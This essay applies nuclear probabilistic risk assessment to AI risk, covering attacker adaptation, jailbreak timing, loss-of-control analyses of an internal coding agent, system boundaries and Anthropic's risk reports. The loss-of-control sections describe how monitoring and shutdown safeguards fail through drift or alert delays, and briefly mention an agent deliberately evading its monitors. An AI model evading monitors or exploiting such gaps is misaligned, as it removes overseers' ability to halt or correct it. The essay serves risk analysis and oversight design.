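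Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, added that the 11 September attacks would have appeared insignificant under this method, because experts would have given each of al-Qaeda's choices a small probability and the product would have been tiny. This argument is weaker, because describing scenarios in more detail makes each one less probable but does not reduce the total risk. The small numbers mislead only if someone treats one scenario's probability as the whole risk, or uses it to decide which targets to protect.

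The committee advised against basing decisions on the 2006 model until the department had fixed it. It recommended that the department explore models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, a reply to Parnell and colleagues, defended PRA as useful for quantifying terrorism risk. Its definition of PRA included decision trees, which the committee favoured, so the two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests.

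### When accurate probabilities mislead

More accurate expert estimates alone would not solve the problem. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) give an example in which both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. Without defences, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. An attacker who wants only to succeed should choose B, so a conventional analysis assigns all the defences to B.

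Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. If the defender has protected only B, expected deaths are:

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

Splitting the defences lowers this to 144,000. The gap widens further if the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. The table shows expected deaths calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

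| What the attacker can find out first | Defend B only | Split the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in every row, but the best defence changes because the attacker will act on information the defender does not have. People who misuse AI models can often get such information with little effort by trying prompts on the model before they commit to a plan.

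### Three ways to keep the event tree

The simplest reply to the adversary objection is to assume an attempt instead of estimating how often attempts occur. The analyst then estimates how likely a capable group is to succeed, as in a design-basis threat. Deleting the first stage of the bioterrorism tree has a similar effect. An AI developer could specify an attacker's skill, budget and time, and then use red-teaming to estimate how often the safeguards would hold.

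The result is a probability per attempt, so nobody can add it to yearly risks or compare it with a core damage frequency. It also doesn't measure deterrence, because identity checks could scare off half of all attackers without changing the chance of success for the rest.

A risk model that starts from an attempted attack still depends partly on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox point out that the chance of success "given" an attack depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait for a good opportunity. Suppose attacks on an AI model succeed 1% of the time on most days, but 50% of the time on one day in a hundred, when a new jailbreak is circulating. A red team working on an ordinary day would measure a 1% success rate. An attacker who picks a day at random would succeed about 1.5% of the time, while one who waits for the jailbreak would succeed half the time.

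Another reply is to model the attacker as a decision-maker, so that the attacker's choice is a result of the calculation. Unlike an event tree, where every fork is a matter of chance, a decision tree has some forks that are choices, and the analyst works out which option best serves the person choosing. The National Research Council committee proposed three models of this kind. In one, the government invests in defences, the attackers observe them and choose their best response, and the government then limits the damage with the resources it has bought.

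This approach requires knowledge of the attackers' aims, options and beliefs, which may be harder to get than a record of past attacks. Standard game theory typically assumes that some of this is common knowledge between the two sides. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis, a hybrid method that doesn't need this assumption. The defender treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain and works out what the attacker would probably do. Experts still have to supply probabilities, but now they do so for the attacker's motives and beliefs.

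Brown and Cox suggest a more cautious version for a defender who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The defender lists the possibilities and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the table, this means splitting the defences, because the worst-case loss is then 144,000 rather than 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful, splitting doubles the expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

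The third reply is to keep estimating the frequency and to revise the estimate often. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI misuse that includes the frequency of initiating events, and names the ability to update estimates with new threat intelligence as a benefit of quantitative modelling. NRC rules require holders of one type of reactor licence to upgrade their PRA every four years, but AI estimates would need more frequent updates because a developer may replace its models several times in that period.

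Frequently revising the estimate means discarding most of the historical data that would make it precise. If serious attempts occur twice a year on average and the analyst trusts only the last six months of records, there is a 37% chance that those records contain no attempts. The estimate also applies only to the current defences. It can help a developer judge this quarter's risk, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of a new safeguard if attackers would adapt to it.

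### Losses of control that build up gradually

In all these cases, an attacker's action starts the sequence, but some losses of control may have no such starting point. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of loss of control: decisive, an open and rapid takeover, and accumulative, in which weaknesses build up until they reach a trigger point.

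An event tree starts with an event that safeguards must respond to. But control over an AI system could erode through hundreds of ordinary decisions, none of which is a failure or requires a response. The analyst then has no clear place to start the tree, so a risk model made only of event trees will omit this kind of loss of control.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets aside event trees, fault trees and bow-ties partly for this reason. The researchers studied an AI coding agent used inside the company that develops it, and drew the system boundary around that company. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to internal code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. They also saw no sound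 basis for quantifying the risk, because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps and no past catastrophe to count.

Their other criticism is that these methods trace accidents to failures of individual parts, and so miss hazards that arise when working parts interact. This criticism is less convincing, and easier to address than the missing trigger, because an analyst can draw a branch for a late warning just as they can for a failed pump.

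### Three analyses of a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues used three methods that do not need a trigger. One of them, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), examines a written plan for running a system, which sets out who may give which instructions and what feedback they receive. Frontier developers do not publish such a plan, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer, using safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. For example, the public documents name someone who can expand a model's internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. A developer may well have such a person without saying so publicly.

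System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses the analyst wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who controls what. Here, a safety team oversees the engineers and the coding agent that change the codebase. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or stopping it too soon. One finding was that, even with every component working as designed, the safety team might send the command to shut down a running agent too late because an alert was stuck in a queue or the approval procedure was slow.

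The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary work varies. The analyst lists the activities in a system, records what each one needs and produces, and considers what happens when several vary at once, each within acceptable limits. In the coding-agent model, setting policies and permissions affects four other activities: using the agent, running it, merging its code and monitoring it. From this, Carlucci and colleagues identified what they call "correlated control drift", in which permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards.

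Drift of this kind can have a large effect on an event tree. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, one harmful change in a thousand gets past all three. If drift triples each miss rate to 30%, 27 in a thousand get through, which is 27 times as many. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

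The three analyses identify possible hazards but are not evidence that any developer has them. FRAM depends on observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work should be done. They acknowledge that other analysts might reach different findings from the same sources, and that the language models they used to suggest some scenarios may have skewed the selection. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it works well for analysing gradual drift but not for analysing an agent deliberately evading its monitors.

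### Thresholds and combined methods

Analysts can answer the no-trigger objection by defining the trigger as the moment a measurement crosses a threshold. Reactor analysts already do this in some cases. ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) gives the example of a small loss of coolant that trips the plant on low pressure or low water level. The trip happens at a definite moment even though the coolant may escape slowly. An AI developer could start an event tree when agents submit more code than reviewers can check, or when the delay between an alert and a response passes a limit. Carlucci and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of data for audits.

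The threshold is hard to choose. Engineers can calculate how much water a reactor core needs, but nobody knows how much poorly reviewed code a company can accept before it loses control. Suppose agents submit 300 changes a week and the number grows by 5% each week. The event tree would start after six weeks with a threshold of 400, and after eleven with a threshold of 500. A yearly frequency also describes the event poorly, because the analyst can predict both dates from the growth rate.

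Crossing the threshold calls on a safeguard only if the developer has already arranged a response. Otherwise, the crossing is only a latent condition. Drift that stays just below every threshold would never start an event tree.

The other reply is to use STPA and FRAM to find scenarios and event trees to quantify them. This works well for the late shutdown command. The initiating event is the agent's first harmful action, and the branches are whether a monitor detects it and whether the command arrives in time. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay that OpenAI reported for monitoring its internal coding agents. If, to use an invented figure, 40% of harmful actions finished within 30 minutes, a shutdown that waited for the review would come too late in at least 40% of cases, however accurate the monitor was.

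Drift is harder to convert into an initiating event. An analyst could treat it as a latent condition and recalculate the tree every month with updated miss rates, but only the developer has the data to measure those rates.

Some findings do not fit an event tree. In another FRAM pattern, agents write code, tests and documentation that reviewers and later agents use to judge what is normal, so any bias in the agents' work gradually becomes part of the checks on that work. An event tree runs in one direction, so it cannot represent this feedback loop. Jackson and colleagues note the same limitation in standard Bayesian networks, another kind of probability model.

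Counting also requires likelihoods, and Carlucci and colleagues chose not to estimate any. They thought estimates based on public information alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding", although a bow-tie study from the same year puts numbers on loss of control. An analyst who combines the methods should therefore report the scenarios without numbers alongside the total. Otherwise the risk estimate will again omit the gradual losses that STPA and FRAM helped to find.

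## Where to draw the boundary of the modelled system

The size of a risk estimate depends on how much it covers. Two analysts could study cyberattacks, one looking at a single AI model and the other at every attack in the country, and report very different numbers without either making a mistake. Reactor analysts also had to choose how much to include, and the 2011 Fukushima accident led many of them to reconsider that choice.

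### Reactors, sites and fuel pools

Most reactor PRAs have covered one reactor, often only while it runs at power. This was convenient because the NRC licenses each reactor separately and a frequency per reactor-year makes plants easy to compare. But reactors often share a site and a grid connection, and a single-reactor PRA treats the neighbouring reactors as part of the surroundings.

At Fukushima Daiichi, a tsunami knocked out most of the power at a site with six reactors, and three cores melted. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged a temporary power cable that workers had laid to Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 probably travelled through shared exhaust pipes into Unit 4 and blew up that building too, although Unit 4's core held no fuel. A PRA of Unit 4 alone would not have included a path to that explosion.

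In an invented example, two reactors share a site, each suffers core damage once in 100,000 years, and a tenth of each reactor's accidents also involve the other. The site then has one double accident per million years. An analyst who treated the reactors as independent would expect one in ten billion years. The figure for each reactor is correct in both cases, but the analyst can't calculate the site's risk from it alone.

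Analysts had also often left spent fuel pools out of their risk models. Used fuel gives off much less heat than a working core, so a cooling failure usually leaves days to respond. At Fukushima, officials feared that Unit 4's pool was losing water while crews were struggling with three damaged reactors. The pool turned out to be intact, but the crews had little time to deal with it.

A reactor produces less heat during shutdown, but shutdown has its own risks because a maintenance crew may have taken safety equipment apart or opened the containment. Analysts can add shutdown states, fuel pools and neighbouring reactors to the model, but each addition needs new data and new event trees. Even with these additions, the nuclear PRA excludes sabotage.

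### Four boundaries for AI

An analyst of AI risk can draw the boundary in four main places, each containing the one before.

| Boundary | What lies inside | What becomes an outside input | Who holds the data | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the bare model can do and tends to do | Prompts, tools, safeguards, users | The developer and anyone who tests the model | The developer, by retraining or withholding the model |
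| AI system | The model with its tools, interface, classifiers and monitors | How many people attack, and how skilled they are | Whoever runs the system | Whoever runs the system, by changing its safeguards or access |
| Developer | All its systems, including internal ones, with its staff, contractors and security | Attackers' aims, other developers' models, the law | The developer and any reviewers it admits | Executives and the board |
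| Society | All developers, attackers, defenders and victims | Background conditions such as wars and recessions | Companies, police and victims each hold a part | Governments, or developers acting together |

The weights are the easiest to study because they stay fixed while everything around them changes. But they do nothing until someone runs them, so they have no exposure basis and no accident frequency. A test of the bare model can supply a conditional probability for one branch of an event tree, such as the chance that the model answers a dangerous question correctly.

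Jackson and colleagues draw the boundary around the AI system. They include the tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks) because most risk modelling would assess all of these together. The same weights can sit behind a chat window with a strict classifier or inside a coding agent that can run commands, and these two systems need different event trees.

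The company running the system may not be the model's developer. If a software firm builds a medical product on a developer's model, the developer may have the transcripts while the firm has records of what happened to the patients. An analyst would need both to follow a sequence from a wrong answer to an injury.

Carlucci and colleagues used the developer boundary in their study of coding agents. They listed six losses the company would find unacceptable and concentrated on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over its internal infrastructure or code. They kept losses to society at a separate, higher level. If someone steals a model, for example, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. Carlucci and colleagues argue that merging the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce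 requirements anyone could act on.

This boundary is sensible for a company that wants a list of things to fix, but the analysis then stops before most of the public harm occurs. As with a Level 1 reactor PRA, a further analysis would have to start from its results. These could be the expected number of model thefts per year and which models the thieves would get.

The developer boundary also gives the developer control over most of the evidence. For example, Californian law already requires catastrophic risk to be assessed, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in the public record as responsible for assessing it, so outsiders cannot check who does.

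Even the developer can miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic missed one of its four cybersecurity incidents in July because its automated search had skipped a set of transcripts. Its staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation group. METR's reviewers have also had to rely on what the company gives them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report.

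Wisakanto and colleagues use the widest boundary. Their method traces the ways an AI system could harm society and the biosphere, directly or indirectly, including harms that spread from one system to another. Only this boundary contains the final harm and everyone who could cause or prevent it. It also requires the most data, much of it held by people who have no reason to share it.

### One hundred attacks

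In an invented example, criminals attempt 100 attacks a year. They use AI in 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 go through developer A's model. An attack succeeds 6% of the time without AI and 9% of the time with it. How much risk does AI add?

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much does AI help one attempt? | 9% − 6% | 3 percentage points |
| How many extra successes come through developer A? | 10 × 0.03 | 0.3 a year |
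| How many extra successes come from AI in general? | 40 × 0.03 | 1.2 a year |
| How many attacks succeed in total? | 60 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.09 | 7.2 a year |

The first three answers measure uplift, the change caused by access to AI. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes uplift similarly, as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. The 3 points are useful for comparing two AI systems, but calculating a yearly risk also requires the number of attempts. A police force planning its budget needs the 7.2, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

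Developer A could also report that attackers used its model in 0.9 successful attacks a year (10 × 0.09). Of these, 0.6 would have succeeded anyway. The 0.9 is an accurate count of involvement, but reading it as harm caused by the model overstates the effect threefold.

The calculation assumes that the people who used AI would otherwise have succeeded 6% of the time. If skilled attackers are more likely to use AI, part of the 3-point difference comes from their skill. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attacks. If 10 of the 40 AI-assisted attempts would never have happened without AI, a world without it would have 90 attempts and 5.4 successes a year. AI would then add 1.8 successes a year rather than 1.2, even though the uplift per attempt is still 3 points.

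Only the widest boundary includes defenders, who also use AI. Suppose their tools cut the success rates to 5% for attacks without AI and 7.5% for attacks with it. The total falls to 6.0 successes a year, the same as if neither side had AI. A developer that measured only its own model would still find that the model raised an attacker's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Both findings would be correct, but a minister who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

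Nobody in this example could do the whole calculation from their own records. Developer A can see at most ten of the attempts, and its transcripts may not show whether those succeeded. The police see some of the successful attacks but often can't tell which model the attackers used. The 60 attempts without AI don't appear in any AI company's logs.

### Operating states for an AI model

The analyst also has to decide which stages of a model's use to include. Different safeguards can apply to the same initiating event at each stage, as they can in each of a reactor's operating states.

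| State | Who can reach the model | Main safeguards | Can the developer stop its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Research staff and test partners | Isolation from outside systems; misuse filters may be off | Yes |
| Internal use | Employees and the agents they run | Monitoring, code review, limits on access | Yes |
| Hosted access | Customers | Refusals, classifiers, account bans | Yes |
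| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Refusals trained into the weights, which users can remove | No |

The 2026 cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened during testing, with the cyber safeguards off. An accident rate measured on the hosted product would not cover these tests, even if the model weights were identical.

Internal use needs its own estimate because a risk model that covered only released products would leave out models that never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on one such model, which Anthropic had no plans to release. According to The Next Web, Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

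Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that certain kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If Anthropic is right, a risk model that covers only the public product would miss most of this risk.

The comparison with reactors has limits. A reactor is in one operating state at a time, so an analyst can weight each state by its share of the year. A developer can host a model for customers, use it internally and test it, all on the same afternoon. The analyst therefore has to count the amount of use in each state:

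Harmful actions per year = Σ (hours of use in state k) × (harmful actions per hour in state k)

In an invented example, a developer's agents work a million hours a year for customers and take one harmful action per ten million hours. They also work 100,000 hours a year inside the company, where they have wider permissions and take one harmful action per 200,000 hours. The expected number of harmful actions is 0.1 a year for customers and 0.5 a year inside the company. Internal use makes up about 9% of the hours and 83% of the harmful actions, so an average over all the hours would hide the much higher rate inside the company.

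Open-weight release has no close equivalent among reactor states, because the developer cannot reverse it.

### The scope of Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set a boundary for the whole company. It introduced regular Risk Reports, which had to cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

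The scope has since changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. Each report now covers the risks of the company's "models and actions" as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. All public models are still in scope. An internal model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. Internal models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research are always in scope.

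The rule for internal models has become narrower in one respect. Under version 3.0, a greater risk of helping someone make a biological weapon could also bring an internal model into scope. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to include a model for that risk alone, though it may still do so voluntarily.

The coverage date works like the plant configuration that reactor analysts fix before they start a PRA. Anthropic set it at 15 July for the report it published on 14 August, using the full 30 days allowed. The gap gives staff time to analyse a stable set of facts, but it meant the report described the company as it was a month before publication. If Anthropic determines that an internal model is much riskier, the policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days, so readers need not wait for the next full report.

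A risk model with a company-wide boundary can still miss risks if its list of what lies inside that boundary is incomplete. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, omitted the platforms on which contractors used Claude without biological classifiers. Anthropic later admitted, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low instead of very low, and it considers other undiscovered gaps of this kind more likely than before.

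The scope rule might not have helped find this gap, because it selects models and the failure was in a route people could use to reach them. A reactor analyst would read the plant's equipment list and also walk through the plant. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a list of every route to a model and the safeguards that actually run on each.

The difference between a model and a company also affects how Anthropic interprets its thresholds. One threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. That pace is a property of a research programme and is hard to infer from a single set of weights.

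In November, Anthropic gave different answers on whether the company and its newest model had met the threshold. In a filing to investors, it said the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents and points out that both statements can be true.

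The distinction could determine whether outsiders review a report. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. On a literal reading of this rule, a finding about the company's progress would not trigger the review, because it doesn't make any particular model highly capable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still request one.

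In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the coverage of internal models because a model can be dangerous before its release. They also noted that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The developer therefore supplies both the boundary of a risk model and most of the numbers used within it.

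### Weights that leave the developer

A developer that publishes a model's weights can contribute to attacks it cannot observe. Suppose developer A from the earlier example replaces its hosted service with a free download. Its ten attackers now run the model on their own computers, so A's records show no attacks. If A counts only attempts made through systems it runs, its reported risk falls to zero even though it has given up its classifiers and account bans.

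The actual risk could rise a great deal if attackers download the weights and remove the model's refusals. In the earlier case of 1,000 hostile attempts a year, the refusals and a classifier together let one attempt through. Without either safeguard, all 1,000 would get an answer. The modelled system therefore has to include how people use the weights after downloading them, even though the developer's data ends at the download. The developer also needs to estimate this risk before release, while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

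Stolen weights raise the same problem, except that the developer didn't choose to release them. If the boundary is drawn around the company, as Carlucci and colleagues draw it, the theft is already a loss, and its effects on the public belong to the higher level. Anthropic takes the analysis further and recommends that all developers of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons argue that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

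Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals A's model and uses the copy in 50 attempts that they would otherwise have made without AI. With the same 3-point uplift, a theft would lead to 1.5 extra successes, or an expected 0.03 per year. This is a tenth of the 0.3 from hosted use, but a risk model that covers only the hosted service would leave it out. The omitted risk would be larger if the thief could use the copy for many years.

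Who counts as a potential thief of model weights also depends on conditions outside the company. For its threshold on automated research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers under such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A new treaty or law could therefore change a developer's estimated risk of theft even if its security stayed the same.

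### Attackers who switch models

Now suppose A keeps its model on its own servers and installs a classifier that stops all ten attackers. If they go back to working without AI, the number of successful attacks falls from 7.2 to 6.9 a year. If they all switch to an equally helpful model from developer B, the number stays at 7.2. A would report the same improvement in both cases, from 0.3 extra successes a year to none.

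To measure the classifier's benefit to the public, an analyst needs to know what fraction of blocked attackers switch. If half of them do, the benefit is 0.15 fewer successes a year. Developer A can see that an account is no longer active but not where its owner went, and B may see a new customer without knowing that A has just banned them. The two companies could work out the fraction by sharing records.

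Switching also makes it hard to divide the harm among developers. Suppose that B's model accounts for the other 30 AI-assisted attacks, and that all the attackers using A's model would switch to B's if A withdrew, and vice versa. Three reasonable rules divide the 1.2 extra successes differently.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign each success to the model used | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
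| Count what would disappear if this developer alone withdrew | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the orders in which both could withdraw | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The rule based on use is the simplest, and its shares add up to the right total, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either company acted. The withdrawal rule does, and it gives each developer a share of zero because its attackers would switch to the other's model. The third rule, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, averages each developer's effect over both orders of withdrawal. The first to withdraw changes nothing and the second removes all 1.2 extra successes, so each receives half. Developer A gets a larger share than its use would suggest because its model would be a complete substitute for B's.

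The withdrawal rule resembles what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that a company's systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This can be a sound basis for a single company's decision. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while AI continued to add 1.2 successful attacks a year.

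Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund think that keeping a promise to pause and then relying on this clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

The current policy limits this in two ways. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not just from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

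Absolute figures from one company still can't give the total for society. Adding A's 0.3 to B's 0.9 is valid only if both companies define an attempt, a success and the no-AI baseline in the same way. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when Anthropic published its August report.

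## Which outcome could play the part of core damage

Reactor operators can compare their risk estimates because nearly all count the same outcome, core damage. AI developers share no such outcome. One might count stolen models and another harmful answers, while a legislator would probably rather count deaths. Any AI candidate needs properties similar to those that made core damage a good surrogate end state. Nuclear engineers have also had to look for alternatives, because some newer reactors lack a core that can be damaged in the usual sense.

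### Why core damage works

Core damage has a physical definition, so engineers can calculate whether a hypothetical accident would overheat the core, and they can check for damage after a real one. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. Analysts count the accident as core damage even though it did little or no measurable harm to the public.

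Core damage also happens inside the plant. The company that runs the reactor owns most of the equipment whose failure could cause the damage, so it has most of the data and can act on the result. Core damage comes before public harm. The containment may still hold, and if it fails, people nearby may have time to leave.

An early end state can also stand in for several later harms. Preventing core damage, for example, prevents both deaths and environmental damage. US reactor safety goals set numerical targets only for deaths, but NRC (1998) noted that environmental damage can be a major effect of accidents like Chernobyl, in which the core is damaged and the containment fails.

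A count of core damage events wouldn't be meaningful if analysts couldn't estimate how often core damage leads to deaths. The NRC's numerical guidelines depend on that estimate.

### Safety goals and guideline values

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to set out how safe it wanted reactors to be. Under its 1986 safety goals, people near a plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

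The NRC then put numbers on these goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, notes that the NRC wanted living near a reactor to be no special cause for concern, and did not regard exceeding 0.1% as a significant added risk in itself.

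Suppose that each year about one person in 2,000 dies in an accident and one in 500 dies of cancer. The goals then allow a nearby resident a yearly risk of one in two million of prompt death and one in 500,000 of death from cancer. Nobody can measure risks that small directly, and calculating them requires a Level 3 PRA, which needs weather and population data. NRC staff therefore derived limits for outcomes that occur earlier in an accident.

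The best-known limits are in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Operators use it when they want to change the conditions under which the NRC licensed their plant.

| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Health risk it stands in for | Later death from cancer | Early death |
| Guideline for the plant's total, per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
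| Increase that staff will consider without a calculated total | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Increase that staff will consider only if the total meets the guideline | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| Increase that staff would not normally consider | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million |

Staff treat these values as indicative and look at both columns. A plant that exactly meets the core damage guideline also meets the release guideline only if at most one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release.

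The link to the safety goals works the same way. A plant that averages one large early release per 100,000 reactor-years meets the prompt-death goal if an average nearby resident has at most a 5% chance of dying soon after such a release. A plant that averages one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years meets the cancer goal if the resident's chance of a fatal cancer, given the accident, is at most 2%. These percentages follow from the round numbers above, and engineers can use a Level 3 PRA to check whether a real plant stays below them.

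White explains that NRC staff derived the surrogate limits conservatively, assuming a large reactor producing 2,441 megawatts of heat and an accident in which radioactive material bypassed the containment. If the real link between core damage and deaths is weaker than they assumed, the public is safer than the limits imply.

The core damage guideline also changes when the link between core damage and release changes. When the containment is open during shutdown work, the NRC considers the release guideline impractical and lets operators use a stricter core damage guideline instead, such as one in 100,000 per reactor-year. This is a tenth of the usual value, which makes sense if a closed containment would stop nine releases in ten.

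An annual average can obscure a short period of much higher risk. The health goals are annual averages, and NRC staff suggested in 1998 that a separate goal might be appropriate for temporary conditions in which the risk is much higher. Suppose a plant runs for 50 weeks at a core damage rate of 1 in 20,000 per year, then for two weeks at 1 in 1,000 per year. Its average for the year is about 1 in 11,600, which meets the guideline, even though the rate was ten times the guideline for two weeks. An AI developer would have the same problem if it averaged the risk from a two-week classifier failure over a year.

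### Reactors for which core damage has no clear meaning

A molten-salt reactor's fuel is already liquid, so an analyst can't define core damage as the overheating of solid fuel. In other designs, coatings on the fuel particles serve part of the containment's function by holding in the radioactive material. A microreactor might produce five megawatts of heat, about a 500th of the output that NRC staff assumed, and it contains far less radioactive material. Core damage in such a reactor could be a much smaller threat to the public, so the usual limit would be too strict.

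ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4, the American PRA standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, replaces core damage with release categories. Analysts group accident sequences by what escapes from the plant, including how much and when, and estimate each group's frequency and consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed a PRA standard for these reactors for trial use, with some exceptions.

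In NEI 18-04, a companion method from the Nuclear Energy Institute (an industry group), designers plot each family of accident sequences by its frequency and the radiation dose it would cause at the edge of the site. The more frequent a sequence is, the smaller the dose it is allowed to cause. NRC staff accept this as one way to choose the accidents that a licence application must analyse.

White divides a similar chart into nine regions. The frequency lines are at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in two million per year, and the dose lines are at 0.1 and 25 rem, which correspond to existing limits for routine and accidental public exposure. (A dose that kills quickly is around 500 rem.) In an invented example, one sequence gives a person at the site edge 0.05 rem once in 1,000 years, and another gives 30 rem once in 100,000 years. The second is a hundred times rarer but contributes six times as much expected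 dose.

If each sequence were only tested separately, a designer could pass by splitting one unacceptable sequence into a hundred acceptable ones. The method therefore also requires designers to add up the risk from all sequences and compare the total with separate targets.

US regulators have since moved further from a single prescribed metric. In 2023, NRC staff proposed making the 0.1% health objectives a licensing requirement under Part 53, a new set of rules for all reactor types, but the commissioners rejected this as too inflexible. Under the final rule, which the NRC issued in 2026, applicants propose their own comprehensive risk metrics and targets for them (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026). The NRC then published a draft guide to acceptable approaches, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial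 Nuclear Plants* (2026), and took comments until September.

This flexibility has a drawback. White warns that people can easily misrepresent or wrongly compare surrogates developed for different technologies. The warning applies even more to AI, where each developer would choose its own metric with no agency to approve it.

Nuclear engineers could replace core damage with radiation dose because dose means the same thing for every reactor and because they can calculate it at the site boundary before anyone is hurt. AI has no such common unit. The nearest equivalents are deaths and dollars, which an analyst can count only after the harm has happened.

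### Counting the final harm

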